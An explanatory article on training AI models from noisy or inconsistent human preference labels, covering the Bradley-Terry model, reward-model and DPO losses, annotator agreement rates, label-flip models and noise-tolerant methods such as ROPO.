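# Learning from noisy or inconsistent human preference labels without discarding errors

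## How models learn from comparisons, and how a label can be wrong

Preference learning trains AI systems on people's choices. A person sees two outputs for the same prompt, such as two chatbot replies to a question, and picks the better one. The developer stores both outputs with a label recording the choice, and many thousands of these preference pairs make up a training set. Developers use this data to turn a language model, which has only learned to continue text, into an assistant that follows instructions. Robotics researchers use preference learning for behaviour that is easy to recognise but hard to write as a formula.

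Some labels are wrong because people click the wrong button, overlook a false statement or choose between two replies they can hardly tell apart. Two careful people may also disagree. How much harm these labels do depends on how the training calculation uses them.

### Why people compare outputs instead of scoring them

A score from 1 to 5 would carry more information than a comparison, but people use the scale differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), fifteen experts on Chinese painting, five for each of three genres, scored 150 paintings and, after a two-day rest, compared the same paintings in pairs. The experts' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, though the paintings themselves may explain part of that spread because each panel saw a different genre. Rankings built from the comparisons agreed better across experts than rankings built from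 the scores. Kendall's W, an agreement measure that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.795 for the comparisons and 0.697 for the scores. Even one person's scale can change from one day to the next, as *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) points out. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used comparisons because they need no scale, and found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores.

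Comparisons are better measurements than scores in several respects, but they have drawbacks and can still be wrong. They show which item is preferred but not by how much, and comparing a whole set takes longer than scoring it. Fifty paintings form 1,225 possible pairs, and although Zhao and colleagues used only half of these, comparing took about 108 expert-hours, while scoring took 7. A single comparison can still be quicker than a single rating, as it was on average for the eight raters who judged image captions in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (Minni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The form of the question also changes the answer. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) compared the ratings annotators gave to two responses side by side with the ratings they gave to each response alone, and found the two inconsistent on 58% of 500 comparisons, perhaps because people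 attend to different qualities in the two settings.

### From choices to scores: the Bradley-Terry model

To learn from choices, a training method needs some assumption about how choices relate to quality. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and which has the same form as the Elo ratings of chess players. It supposes that every output $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

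$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a probability between 0 and 1. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding 10 to both doesn't change it.

Suppose one reply scores 3 and the other 2. The gap is 1, and $\sigma(1) = 1/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$. Of a hundred labels on this pair, about 73 will favour the higher-scoring reply and 27 the other, even if no labeller makes a mistake. With a gap of 0 the split is even, and with a gap of 3 the higher-scoring reply wins 95% of the time. A data set can therefore contain many contradictory labels and still match the model's predictions exactly.

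The curve fits real choices fairly well, at least in one large case. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) compared the accuracy of its scoring models at each score gap with the accuracy the curve predicts, $\sigma$ of that gap. Models trained only on helpfulness comparisons followed the curve closely, while models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident. This check measures how well the scores predict the annotators' choices, not whether the annotators chose well.

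### The reward-model loss and the DPO loss

A loss is a number that training tries to make small. For a reward model, a network that gives each output a score, the standard loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs, $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the output recorded as the winner, and $y_l$ is the output recorded as the loser. The network $r_\phi$ has adjustable parameters $\phi$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data. Minimising this loss finds the scores that make the recorded labels most probable.

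Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, then uses the reward model to score the language model's outputs. Training raises the expected score minus a penalty for diverging from the reference model, a fixed earlier version of the language model. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the detour through a separate reward model is unnecessary. Write $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the probability that the language model with parameters $\theta$ gives to output $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the same probability under the reference model. The penalised problem has an exact solution, $\pi^*(y\mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}/Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the score gives

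$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

$Z(x)$ is hopeless to compute, since it sums over every possible output. But it is the same for both outputs of a pair, and Bradley-Terry uses only the difference of scores, so it cancels. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimization, or DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w)-s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big], \qquad s_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

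The score of an output, $s_\theta$, is now $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of the output's probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model. A larger $\beta$ keeps the trained model closer to the reference model.

### How hard each label pushes

Both losses are averages of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model being trained gives to the recorded label of a pair. Training adjusts the parameters along the gradient, the direction in which the loss changes fastest. If $\Delta$ is the score of the recorded winner minus that of the loser, then $p=\sigma(\Delta)$, and the derivative of $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$ with respect to $\Delta$ is $-(1-p)$. For DPO the full gradient is

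$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[(1-p)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\big].$$

The inner bracket makes the recorded winner more probable and the loser less so. The factor $1-p$, the gradient weight, sets how hard.

At the start of DPO the model is identical to its reference, so every pair has $p=0.5$ and a weight of 0.5. Suppose that after some training the model assigns a 95% probability to A being preferred over B. A label that favours A then has a weight of 0.05. If the label mistakenly favoured B instead, $p$ would be 0.05 and the weight would be 0.95, nineteen times that of the correct label.

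The weighting is useful because a model should learn most from the pairs it gets wrong, and Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without it could make the language model degenerate. But a small $p$ means only that the model and the label disagree, not which of them is wrong.

### The order of the stages

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the training sequence that much later work follows. It starts with a model pretrained to predict text on a huge scale. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers written by people, here to about 13,000 prompts. In preference training, the last stage, annotators ranked four to nine outputs for each prompt, which gave 6 to 36 pairs, and these pairs were used to train a reward model for reinforcement learning. DPO combines the reward model and the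 reinforcement learning into one step, and usually uses the fine-tuned model as its reference.

When no fine-tuned model is available, Rafailov and colleagues make one by training on the preferred outputs in the preference data. A reversed label already does harm at this stage, because the worse output is among the examples the model learns to imitate. The sequence of training stages also varies. Bai and colleagues did no supervised fine-tuning on written answers, but gave their scoring models a separate round of pretraining on other preference data.

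For simulated robots, Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of behaviour clips, each one to two seconds long, and applied the Bradley-Terry formula to the sum of the predicted rewards over each clip. Training runs in a loop in which the robot acts, people compare clips, the reward model updates, and the robot trains against the new reward and produces new clips. About 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. But an untrained robot only flails, and comparing two clips of flailing teaches little. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) tested two algorithms, one of which, PEBBLE, therefore begins with unsupervised pre-training, in which the robot explores as many different situations as it can before anyone compares clips. *B-Pref* also replaces the human with a script with access to the true reward, so that researchers can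 choose the kind and rate of errors to add.

### Four reasons a label can cause trouble

An annotator who sees that Canberra is the right answer to "What is the capital of Australia?" may still slip and click on the other answer. Inattention also produces wrong labels. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) gives the example of two clips whose difference lies in a barely visible football. Slips happen even when one output is far better, but the plain Bradley-Terry model makes them extremely unlikely in such cases. At a reward gap of 8, it gives the worse output about a 1 in 3,000 chance of being preferred. Christiano and colleagues allowed for slips by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, which amounts to reversing 5% of labels.

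If two summaries differ by one adjective and their scores differ by 0.1, annotators pick the better one 52.5% of the time. In a near tie like this, neither label is really an error, but either one carries very little information. Christiano and colleagues let people declare a tie and recorded it as half a vote for each option, while Bai and colleagues left out comparisons where the annotator had marked the weakest available preference. Some annotators may have no preference at all and answer only because the task requires it. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) calls such responses non-attitudes and recommends excluding them or giving them less weight.

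Systematic bias is harder to spot because it is consistent. Someone who favours length will repeatedly choose a padded page with a mistake over two correct sentences. Bai and colleagues noticed that their workers often preferred replies with web links that did not work. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), overall quality scores reflected refusals to answer most strongly and factual errors only weakly. Collecting more labels from the same people does not help, because the extra labels repeat the bias.

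Annotators sometimes disagree because they want different things. If one reply to a borderline request declines and the other helps with a warning, two annotators may each pick the reply they prefer and still choose differently. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) traced disagreements in two data sets to refusals, taste in style and prompts with more than one sensible reading, as well as to plain errors. Agreement also varies by subject. The experts in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) agreed more on law than on the arts. Treating the minority's labels as mistakes would train their view out of the model.

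In every case, the stored record contains only a prompt, two outputs and a label. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) describes it as difficult to tell differing opinions from low confidence or poor annotation. Showing the same person the pair again would help somewhat, because a slip probably won't recur and a near tie may be labeled either way, while biases and opinions persist. Asking other people would then reveal differences of opinion, but a bias that everyone shares would still look like consensus. Neither check is possible if the data set has only one label per pair.

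### The uniform flip model

Most of the mathematics in this field starts from a much simpler picture. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that each recorded label is the reverse of the true one with a fixed probability $\varepsilon$, the flip rate, whatever the pair contains. They require $\varepsilon<1/2$, because at one half the labels would be coin tosses. The "true" label here is the choice the person would have recorded without the flip, and that choice is itself a Bradley-Terry draw. For a score gap $\Delta$, the chance that the recorded label favours the better output is

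$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(\Delta)+\varepsilon\,\sigma(-\Delta).$$

With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and a gap of 1, this lowers the 73% to about 68%. With a gap of 5, it lowers 99% to 89%, and the probability stays below 90% however large the gap. Flips are therefore most visible on easy pairs, where Bradley-Terry predicts almost no disagreement.

This model describes only one of the four kinds of trouble, the slip, and only when it is equally likely on every pair, such as a misclick. Bradley-Terry already accounts for near ties, biases depend on what the outputs contain, and a difference of opinion has no single true label to reverse. Chowdhury and colleagues intend their method for both "incorrect and ambiguous" pairs, so they use one constant for two different problems. Li and colleagues let the flip probability vary with the pair, and the uniform model is the special case where it stays constant.

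A developer who can't go back to the annotators must drop the suspect pairs, flip their labels, or keep every pair as recorded and change the training objective to allow for errors. Dropping and flipping both require deciding whether each label is wrong. The most obvious evidence of a wrong label is a low $p$, but a correct label also has a low $p$ when the model hasn't yet learned what the label teaches. A filter can therefore throw away the most useful pairs, and flipping a correct label adds a new error. Changing the objective avoids judging each pair but requires an assumption about how the errors arise, so an objective designed for misclicks may not help when annotators favor long answers.

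## How noisy preference data is, and what standard training does with the errors

Researchers can't directly count the wrong labels in a preference data set, because that would require a second set of labels known to be correct. Instead, they measure agreement by showing two people the same pairs of outputs and recording how often both pick the same one. People choosing at random would agree half the time, so 50% is effectively the baseline.

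### How often people agree

Ouyang and colleagues report that the labelers who compared outputs for OpenAI's InstructGPT agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second group, whom OpenAI hired without a screening test and whose labels it did not use for training, agreed 77.3% of the time. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports similar agreement on summaries of Reddit posts, with 72% between labelers and 73% between the researchers. The researchers agreed about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same model, about 80% when one came from a model and the other from a person, and about 95% on comparisons they had discussed with each other. Either the discussion revealed things that one of them had missed, or one persuaded the other.

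Much of the research on noisy labels uses HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their own crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites this figure as a reason to distrust the labels. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) reports higher agreement, 78%, between two of its authors on 200 new pairs of replies to HH-RLHF prompts. Agreement also depends on what is being judged. Annotators for *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, agreed on 70% of helpfulness comparisons and 86% of harmlessness comparisons.

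Agreement can be much higher when the question has a right answer. Minni and colleagues' eight raters agreed 95% of the time on which of two captions better fitted an image, and their majority vote matched the reference answer on every pair. But a right answer doesn't guarantee high agreement. For *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (2026), annotators judged 900 pairs of images, where one image in each pair was meant to be a clearly better match for the description. Their average Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.681, with a range of 0.405 to 0.874 across pairs of annotators.

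Ties make agreement figures hard to compare. In *RRHF* (2023), reviewers gave the same answer on 57.7% of 30 shared pairs and chose opposite winners on only 15.6%. The remaining disagreements involved a tie. *Peering Through Preferences* reports 62.7% agreement when annotators could answer "equal". People also differ widely in how often they declare ties. Among Zhao and colleagues' painting experts, one never did and another did so on 25.7% of comparisons. In *MER 2026* (2026), a competition on recognising emotions in video, three annotators chose between two descriptions or declared a tie, and they reached a consensus on only 380 of 1,000 samples.

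### From disagreement to an error rate

Suppose that every pair has a right answer, and that each of two annotators misses it with probability $e$, independently of the other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$A=(1-e)^2+e^2=1-2e(1-e), \qquad\text{so}\qquad e=\frac{1-\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}.$$

An agreement rate of 73% then implies that each person errs about 16% of the time. The disagreement rate of 27% is higher because either person's mistake can cause a disagreement.

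| Comparison | Agreement | Disagreement | Implied error per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, training labelers (Ouyang and colleagues) | 72.6% | 27.4% | 16.4% |
| InstructGPT, second group (Ouyang and colleagues) | 77.3% | 22.7% | 13.1% |
| HH-RLHF, researchers and crowdworkers (Wang and colleagues) | 63% | 37% | 24.5% |
| Helpfulness (*RMB*) | 70% | 30% | 18.4% |
| Harmlessness (*RMB*) | 86% | 14% | 7.6% |
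| Image captions (Minni and colleagues) | 95% | 5% | 2.6% |

Data from the summarization project allow a rough check of the simple model, in which errors are independent and equally likely on every pair. On pairs with several labels, a single labeler agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority of three labelers agreed with them 77% of the time. That is close to the simple model's prediction of about 78%. If all the disagreement came from pairs on which everyone guesses at random, the majority would have agreed with the researchers no more often than a single labeler did. The check can't detect mistakes that labelers and researchers share.

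The calculation fails if errors are concentrated on hard pairs. If annotators do no worse than chance on any pair, 73% agreement is compatible with any average error rate from 16% to 27%. The rate is 16% when all pairs are equally hard, and 27% when annotators guess on about half the pairs and make no mistakes on the others. Near ties are common enough for this to matter. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) points out that reward models give the two replies almost the same score in a large share of HH-RLHF pairs. The calculation also fails if annotators differ in skill. In the HH-RLHF row, if the researchers were always right, the crowdworkers would be wrong 37% of the time.

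Shared bias is worse because it raises both agreement and error. If every annotator picks a padded answer over a better short one on a tenth of the pairs, those pairs show perfect agreement, and an overall agreement rate of 73% would then imply about 27% errors. Differences of opinion lower agreement without adding errors. If two equal camps of annotators disagree on 54% of the pairs, agreement can be 73% with no errors.

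*Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (2024), the only direct study of the causes of disagreement, had three members of a research lab relabel 160 HH-RLHF pairs with the added options "both are good" and "both are bad". The majority preferred the originally rejected reply in 25% of cases and called both replies bad in another 25%. The researchers attributed only 2% of the low-agreement pairs to mislabeling, but 37% to different thresholds (how harmful is too harmful, for example), 29% to different criteria and 28% to subjective questions. The 2% probably understates the share of mistakes in the whole data set, because three careful people will usually agree about an obvious mistake, which keeps that pair out of the low-agreement group.

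### Where "20 to 40% noisy" comes from

Papers on robust training often begin by stating that 20 to 40% of preference labels are noisy. A main source for this range is *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024), which collected noise rates from earlier work. Its only figure for human annotators, 19–37%, comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023).

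In that study, two human judges agreed 81% of the time when both named a winner and 63% of the time when ties counted as answers, so they disagreed 19% and 37% of the time. The 37% includes every case in which one judge saw a tie and the other didn't. Under the independence assumption, the 19% implies an error rate of about 11% per person. Gao and colleagues attribute the labels to crowd workers, but the judges were mostly graduate students, whom the study counted as experts. The other rates in the collection are for AI judges and reward models, and they combine those models' errors with any errors in the reference labels.

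*ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a noise-tolerant training method, puts the noise rate at 20–40% "across various scenarios" for both human and AI annotators. The upper end is implausible if errors are independent random flips. Two annotators who each erred 40% of the time would agree on 52% of pairs, barely above chance. Even at 20%, they would agree on only 68%, less than the InstructGPT labelers did. The crowdworker agreement figure for HH-RLHF allows an error rate of up to about 25%.

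For that data set, later papers often cite Wang and colleagues for a noise rate of 25% or more. They trained ten reward models on the same pairs in different random orders and averaged the score gap between the recorded winner and loser. For about 25% of the training pairs the average was negative, meaning that the models scored the recorded loser higher on average. This doesn't by itself show that a label is wrong, since the Bradley-Terry model predicts many such labels on close pairs even when annotators make no mistakes. GPT-4's relabeling of validation pairs is better evidence. Its choice matched the recorded label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the largest positive gaps, 54.4% of pairs with gaps near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 with the most negative gaps. Some labels in the last group are very probably wrong, unless GPT-4 and the reward models share a bias.

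### What flips do to the ideal solution

Take one pair, A and B, and write $q$ for the true probability that a person prefers A. With $q$ in place of $\sigma(\Delta)$, the uniform flip formula for the share of labels recorded for A simplifies to

$$\tilde q=q+\varepsilon(1-2q).$$

If the model gives A the probability $m$, its average loss on this pair is $-\tilde q\log m-(1-\tilde q)\log(1-m)$. This loss is lowest at $m=\tilde q$, so with unlimited data, a model trained on the standard loss learns $\tilde q$, the probability that the label favors A after flips. Liang and colleagues prove this for DPO and conclude that DPO is not noise-tolerant.

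At a flip rate of 20%, a true probability of 0.9 becomes $0.9+0.2\times(1-1.8)=0.74$. The order of the two outputs survives, because

$$\tilde q-\tfrac12=(1-2\varepsilon)\big(q-\tfrac12\big),$$

and the factor $1-2\varepsilon$ is positive while $\varepsilon$ is below one half. What shrinks is the model's confidence. The score gap behind 0.9 is 2.2 and the one behind 0.74 is about 1.05. At this flip rate no learned gap can exceed 1.39, however lopsided the true preference.

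The guarantee covers only each compared pair on its own. Because flips compress large gaps more than small ones, they can reverse the order of outputs that nobody compared directly. For example, if A beats C by a true gap of 5, B beats D by 2.4, and D beats C by 2.4, then A is better than B by 0.2. With 20% of labels flipped, the learned gap between A and C is 1.36, and the two smaller gaps are 1.10 each. B is then 2.20 above C, so it ranks above A. Correcting for a known flip rate can undo this compression.

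### Why training still suffers

Even if flips mostly lower a model's confidence, they can still do harm, because errors cancel only on average and real data sets are finite. Each flip weakens the signal without reducing the randomness of the votes, so the number of labels needed to tell which output is better grows roughly as $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the flip rate. Compared with flip-free data, that is 2.8 times as many labels at a flip rate of 20%, 25 times as many at 40% and 100 times as many at 45%.

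Most pairs have a single label, so no other label of the same pair can offset an error. A network can learn the correct preference from similar pairs, or it can memorise the label. The loss $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the labelled preference, always rewards memorising, because it keeps falling as $p$ approaches 1, whether the label is right or wrong. Ouyang and colleagues found that when they shuffled all comparisons into one data set, a single pass was enough for the reward model to overfit, because each output appeared in several comparisons. Keeping all comparisons for a prompt together in one training step prevented this.

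Liang and colleagues observed a pattern consistent with memorised errors when they trained Mistral-7B on Reddit summaries with DPO. With 20% of labels flipped, the model's win rate against the data set's preferred summaries fell from 56.8% after the first pass through the data to 48.6% after the third. Llama-2-7B's win rate fell from 42.4% to 39.2% with the flipped labels, but rose from 49.0% to 53.6% between the first and second pass without added flips.

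The gradient weight, $1-p$, adds to the problem. Suppose the pair with a learned probability of 0.74 has 100 labels. The 74 that favour A have a weight of 0.26 each and the 26 that favour B have a weight of 0.74 each, so the two groups have equal total weight. About a quarter of the labels therefore supply half the weight, and 18 of those 26 are flips. With plentiful data, this balance gives the model the right average. But when each pair has only one label, no other labels on that pair offset the heavy weight of a wrong one.

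### What the errors cost

Gao and colleagues measured how much label errors harm training by adding the errors themselves. The two tasks were summarising Reddit posts and giving helpful replies in Anthropic's dialogues. They treated the scores of a large reward model (T5-XXL, 11 billion parameters) as the true preferences. A smaller language model (T5-Large, 770 million) wrote eight outputs per prompt, which the researchers grouped into four pairs and labeled using the large model's scores, with errors added. They then trained the small model on these labels with DPO and counted how often its outputs beat those of its starting version, as judged by the large model.

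They produced errors in three ways: by reversing labels at random, by drawing each label from a Bradley-Terry curve flattened until the desired share came out wrong, and by adding random amounts to the scores before comparing them. The kind of noise made no significant difference at a given rate. The rate mattered a great deal:

- Below 30% noise, 10 more percentage points cost less than 10 points of win rate.
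- Above 40%, 10 more points cost 20 to 30 points of win rate.
- At 45% the trained model still beat its starting version more than half the time, and at 50% it no longer did.

The often quoted warning that 10 points of extra noise can lower the win rate by 30 points therefore applies as the noise rate approaches 50%, where labels become random and $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ grows fastest. Raising $\beta$ to keep the model closer to its reference generally did not help. Stronger dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, made results significantly worse.

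In later work, larger models lost less performance in most cases. Liang and colleagues reversed 20% or 40% of the labels in three data sets and trained two 7-billion-parameter models with DPO. GPT-4 judged the models' outputs against those of an older OpenAI model or, for summaries, against the preferred summaries in the data set.

| DPO win rate (Liang and colleagues) | No added flips | 20% added | 40% added |
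|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 90.6% | 86.2% | 82.7% |
| Mistral-7B, Alpaca Comparison | 69.8% | 68.3% | 65.8% |
| Mistral-7B, Reddit summaries | 63.0% | 56.8% | 49.6% |
| Llama-2-7B, UltraFeedback | 60.5% | 56.2% | 54.0% |
| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca Comparison | 51.1% | 46.1% | 44.7% |
| Llama-2-7B, Reddit summaries | 56.8% | 42.4% | 35.2% |

Randomly flipping 40% of the labels lowered win rates by 4 to 22 points, with the largest drop for summaries. The original labels, used in the first column, also contain errors. If 16% of them were already wrong, flipping 40% at random would bring the total to about 43%, so these runs probably came close to the steep region that Gao and colleagues found. The two studies also used different judges and opponents, so the sizes of their losses are only loosely comparable.

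Experiments that add flipped labels give little evidence about the harm done by errors already in the data. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) reports that a language model did worse when its reward model was trained on all of the paper's HH-RLHF pairs than when it was trained only on pairs classed as robust. The excluded pairs included ambiguous ones as well as suspected errors, so this result doesn't separate the effect of errors from that of ambiguity.

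### When standard training can withstand flips

Im and Li (2026) proved in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* that standard training can tolerate a high flip rate under certain conditions. Their theorem covers DPO and two related losses: IPO, which replaces DPO's logistic curve with a squared penalty, and SLiC, which uses a hinge-shaped one. The theorem bounds the risk, which is the share of new pairs on which the model ranks the wrong answer first.

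The setting is a simple one with two possible answers, each a single token (a word or piece of a word). One answer is right for half of the prompts and the other for the rest. The model represents each prompt as a point on a sphere in $d$ dimensions, and the two groups of prompts cluster around different directions. Each cluster follows a von Mises–Fisher distribution, the equivalent of a bell curve on a sphere, and $\gamma$ measures how tight the cluster is. Label flips are random, and training stops early, while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value.

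If the directions differ enough, then with high probability over data sets of $N$ examples,

$$\text{risk}\le c\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{d\gamma^2}{5(2+\gamma)}\Big)\quad\text{whenever}\quad \varepsilon\le\frac12-\mathcal{O}\!\Big(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\Big).$$

Here $c$ is a constant, and $\mathcal{O}$ hides another constant factor. The flip rate appears only in the condition, not in the bound on the risk. With tight clusters and enough data, accuracy hardly falls until $\varepsilon$ nears one half, then drops almost linearly to chance. With looser clusters, the number of examples must grow at least as fast as $1/\big(\gamma^2(1-2\varepsilon)^2\big)$, up to logarithmic factors.

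Im and Li tested the prediction on artificial clusters in 512 dimensions, averaging 100 runs per setting, and found that accuracy held up better with tighter clusters and more data. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B for two passes on Anthropic's collections of statements about AI behaviours, with flip rates from 0 to 50%. Statements about willingness to make "acausal trades" formed well-separated clusters, with centres 18.3 apart, while the centres for statements about a desire to remove safety precautions were only 5.1 apart. Accuracy on the acausal trade statements held up at much higher flip rates than accuracy on the safety statements, which soon began to fall steadily. Separation also depended on the model. An instruction-tuned version of Llama had the widest gaps and was the most robust, while a 3-billion-parameter version had the narrowest gaps and was the least robust.

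The assumptions fit these statements better than they fit chatbot replies. In the Llama representations, the vectors varied in length by less than 1% and pointed in nearly the same direction as their group's average, as the theorem requires. But learning one distinction between two short answers is much easier than ranking free-form replies on many qualities, and the early stopping leaves out the later passes, in which a model can memorise the label errors. Im and Li expect the result to hold with the average flip rate when some examples are more likely to be mislabelled than others. That seems reasonable if the errors are unrelated to the content, but a consistent preference for long answers would shift the learned boundary as well as weaken the signal. They suggest that developers measure the separation in their chosen model before training and use a noise-tolerant loss when it is small.

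## Removing or flipping suspect labels

If a developer could identify every wrong label, removing or flipping those labels would leave a clean data set on which ordinary DPO works as intended. Most methods use the loss of a partly trained model to look for wrong labels.

### A high loss as evidence of an error

Learning from one correct label helps a network fit others. If thousands of pairs favour the reply that answers the question, learning this pattern lowers the network's loss on all of them. A flipped label goes against the pattern, so the network can fit it only by memorising that one pair, which takes longer. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research showing that networks learn general patterns first and fit the errors afterwards. Partway through training, a high loss $-\log p$ therefore suggests that the recorded label is wrong. The loss can't identify flipped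 labels at the very start of DPO, when $p$ is 0.5 for every pair, or after enough passes for the network to have memorised them too.

Researchers use this small-loss premise widely in image classification, where most pictures have one right answer. Preference data more often contain real disagreement. If 60% of people prefer A to B, 40% of honest labels contradict the majority, and they have the same loss as labels flipped by mistake.

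### ROPO's filter

ROPO, the method of Liang and colleagues, gives each of the $N$ pairs a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 and minimises the weighted loss over the weights and the model's parameters together:

$$\min_{\theta,\,w}\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N w_i\,\ell_i(\theta)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad 0\le w_i\le 1,\quad \sum_{i=1}^N w_i=(1-f)N.$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on pair $i$ and $f$ is the share of pairs to discard. Fixing the total weight rules out the trivial solution of setting every weight to zero.

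The optimal weights are 1 for the $(1-f)N$ pairs with the lowest losses and 0 for the rest, so each pair is either kept in full or dropped rather than partly trusted. Suppose one of these low-loss pairs had a weight below 1. Since the total is fixed, some pair with a higher loss must have a weight above 0. Moving a little weight from the high-loss pair to the low-loss one keeps the total and lowers the objective, so the original weights weren't optimal. With losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.6 and a total weight of 2, for example, weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.5 give a sum of 1.25, while 1, 1 and 0 give 0.7.

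ROPO alternates between training the model with the pairs' weights fixed and dropping the highest-loss pairs with the model fixed. In the main experiments, it drops 20% of the pairs. Neither step can raise the objective, so its value converges. Convergence doesn't guarantee that the dropped pairs are the mislabelled ones, because that depends on how well the loss separates flipped labels from correct ones.

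### Why the DPO loss separates flips poorly

Take two pairs on which 60% of people prefer the better output, in a data set with 30% flips. A fully trained DPO model gives a correct label on the first pair a probability of $0.6+0.3\times(1-1.2)=0.54$. If the label on the second pair is a flip, the model gives it 0.46. These values are only 8 points apart, so an unfinished model is certain to rank the two labels properly only if its probabilities are within 4 points of their final values. Liang and colleagues prove the general condition, in which $\delta$ is the model's largest distance from its final probabilities and $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the true probabilities of preferring the better output in each pair:

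$$\delta<\frac{1-2\varepsilon}{2}\,(q_1+q_2-1).$$

With true preferences of 90%, the margin grows to 16 points. Near ties are therefore the worst case for a filter.

To weaken the pull of labels that the model contradicts, Liang and colleagues replace DPO's gradient weight, $1-p$, with

$$w_{\text{ROPO}}=\frac{4\alpha}{(1+\alpha)^2}\,(1-p)(1+\alpha p),\qquad \alpha\ge1,$$

where the fraction in front scales the maximum to 1. The main experiments use $\alpha=14$, for which the weight peaks at $p\approx0.46$.

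| Probability $p$ of the recorded label | DPO weight | ROPO weight ($\alpha=14$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.40 |

ROPO cuts the 19-to-1 ratio between the last row and the first to 2.3 to 1. Integrating the weight gives the loss

$$\ell_{\text{ROPO}}=\frac{4\alpha}{(1+\alpha)^2}\big[-\log p+\alpha(1-p)\big],$$

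which is DPO's loss plus a multiple of $1-p$.

The added term tolerates uniform flips. If a share $\tilde q$ of the labels favours A and the model gives A the probability $m$, the average of $1-p$ is $\tilde q(1-m)+(1-\tilde q)m$. This is linear in $m$, so its minimum is at $m=1$ if $\tilde q$ is above one half and at $m=0$ if $\tilde q$ is below. Flips at a rate under 50% never move $\tilde q$ across one half, so they leave the solution unchanged. The drawback is that a 51% preference and a 99% preference both become certainties. Liang and colleagues keep some of the DPO loss partly because its softer probabilities might stop a model from discriminating against minorities.

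The new term's ideal probabilities are 0 and 1, so a model can be almost 50 points away from them and still give a flipped label the higher loss. The limit for DPO is 4 points in the example because its final values are only 4 points from 50%. In both cases, the model only has to be on the correct side of 50%. Both losses also fall steadily as $p$ rises, so for any given model they rank the pairs identically, and a filter would drop the same ones. Any advantage has to come from training on the new loss, which pushes the probabilities further apart.

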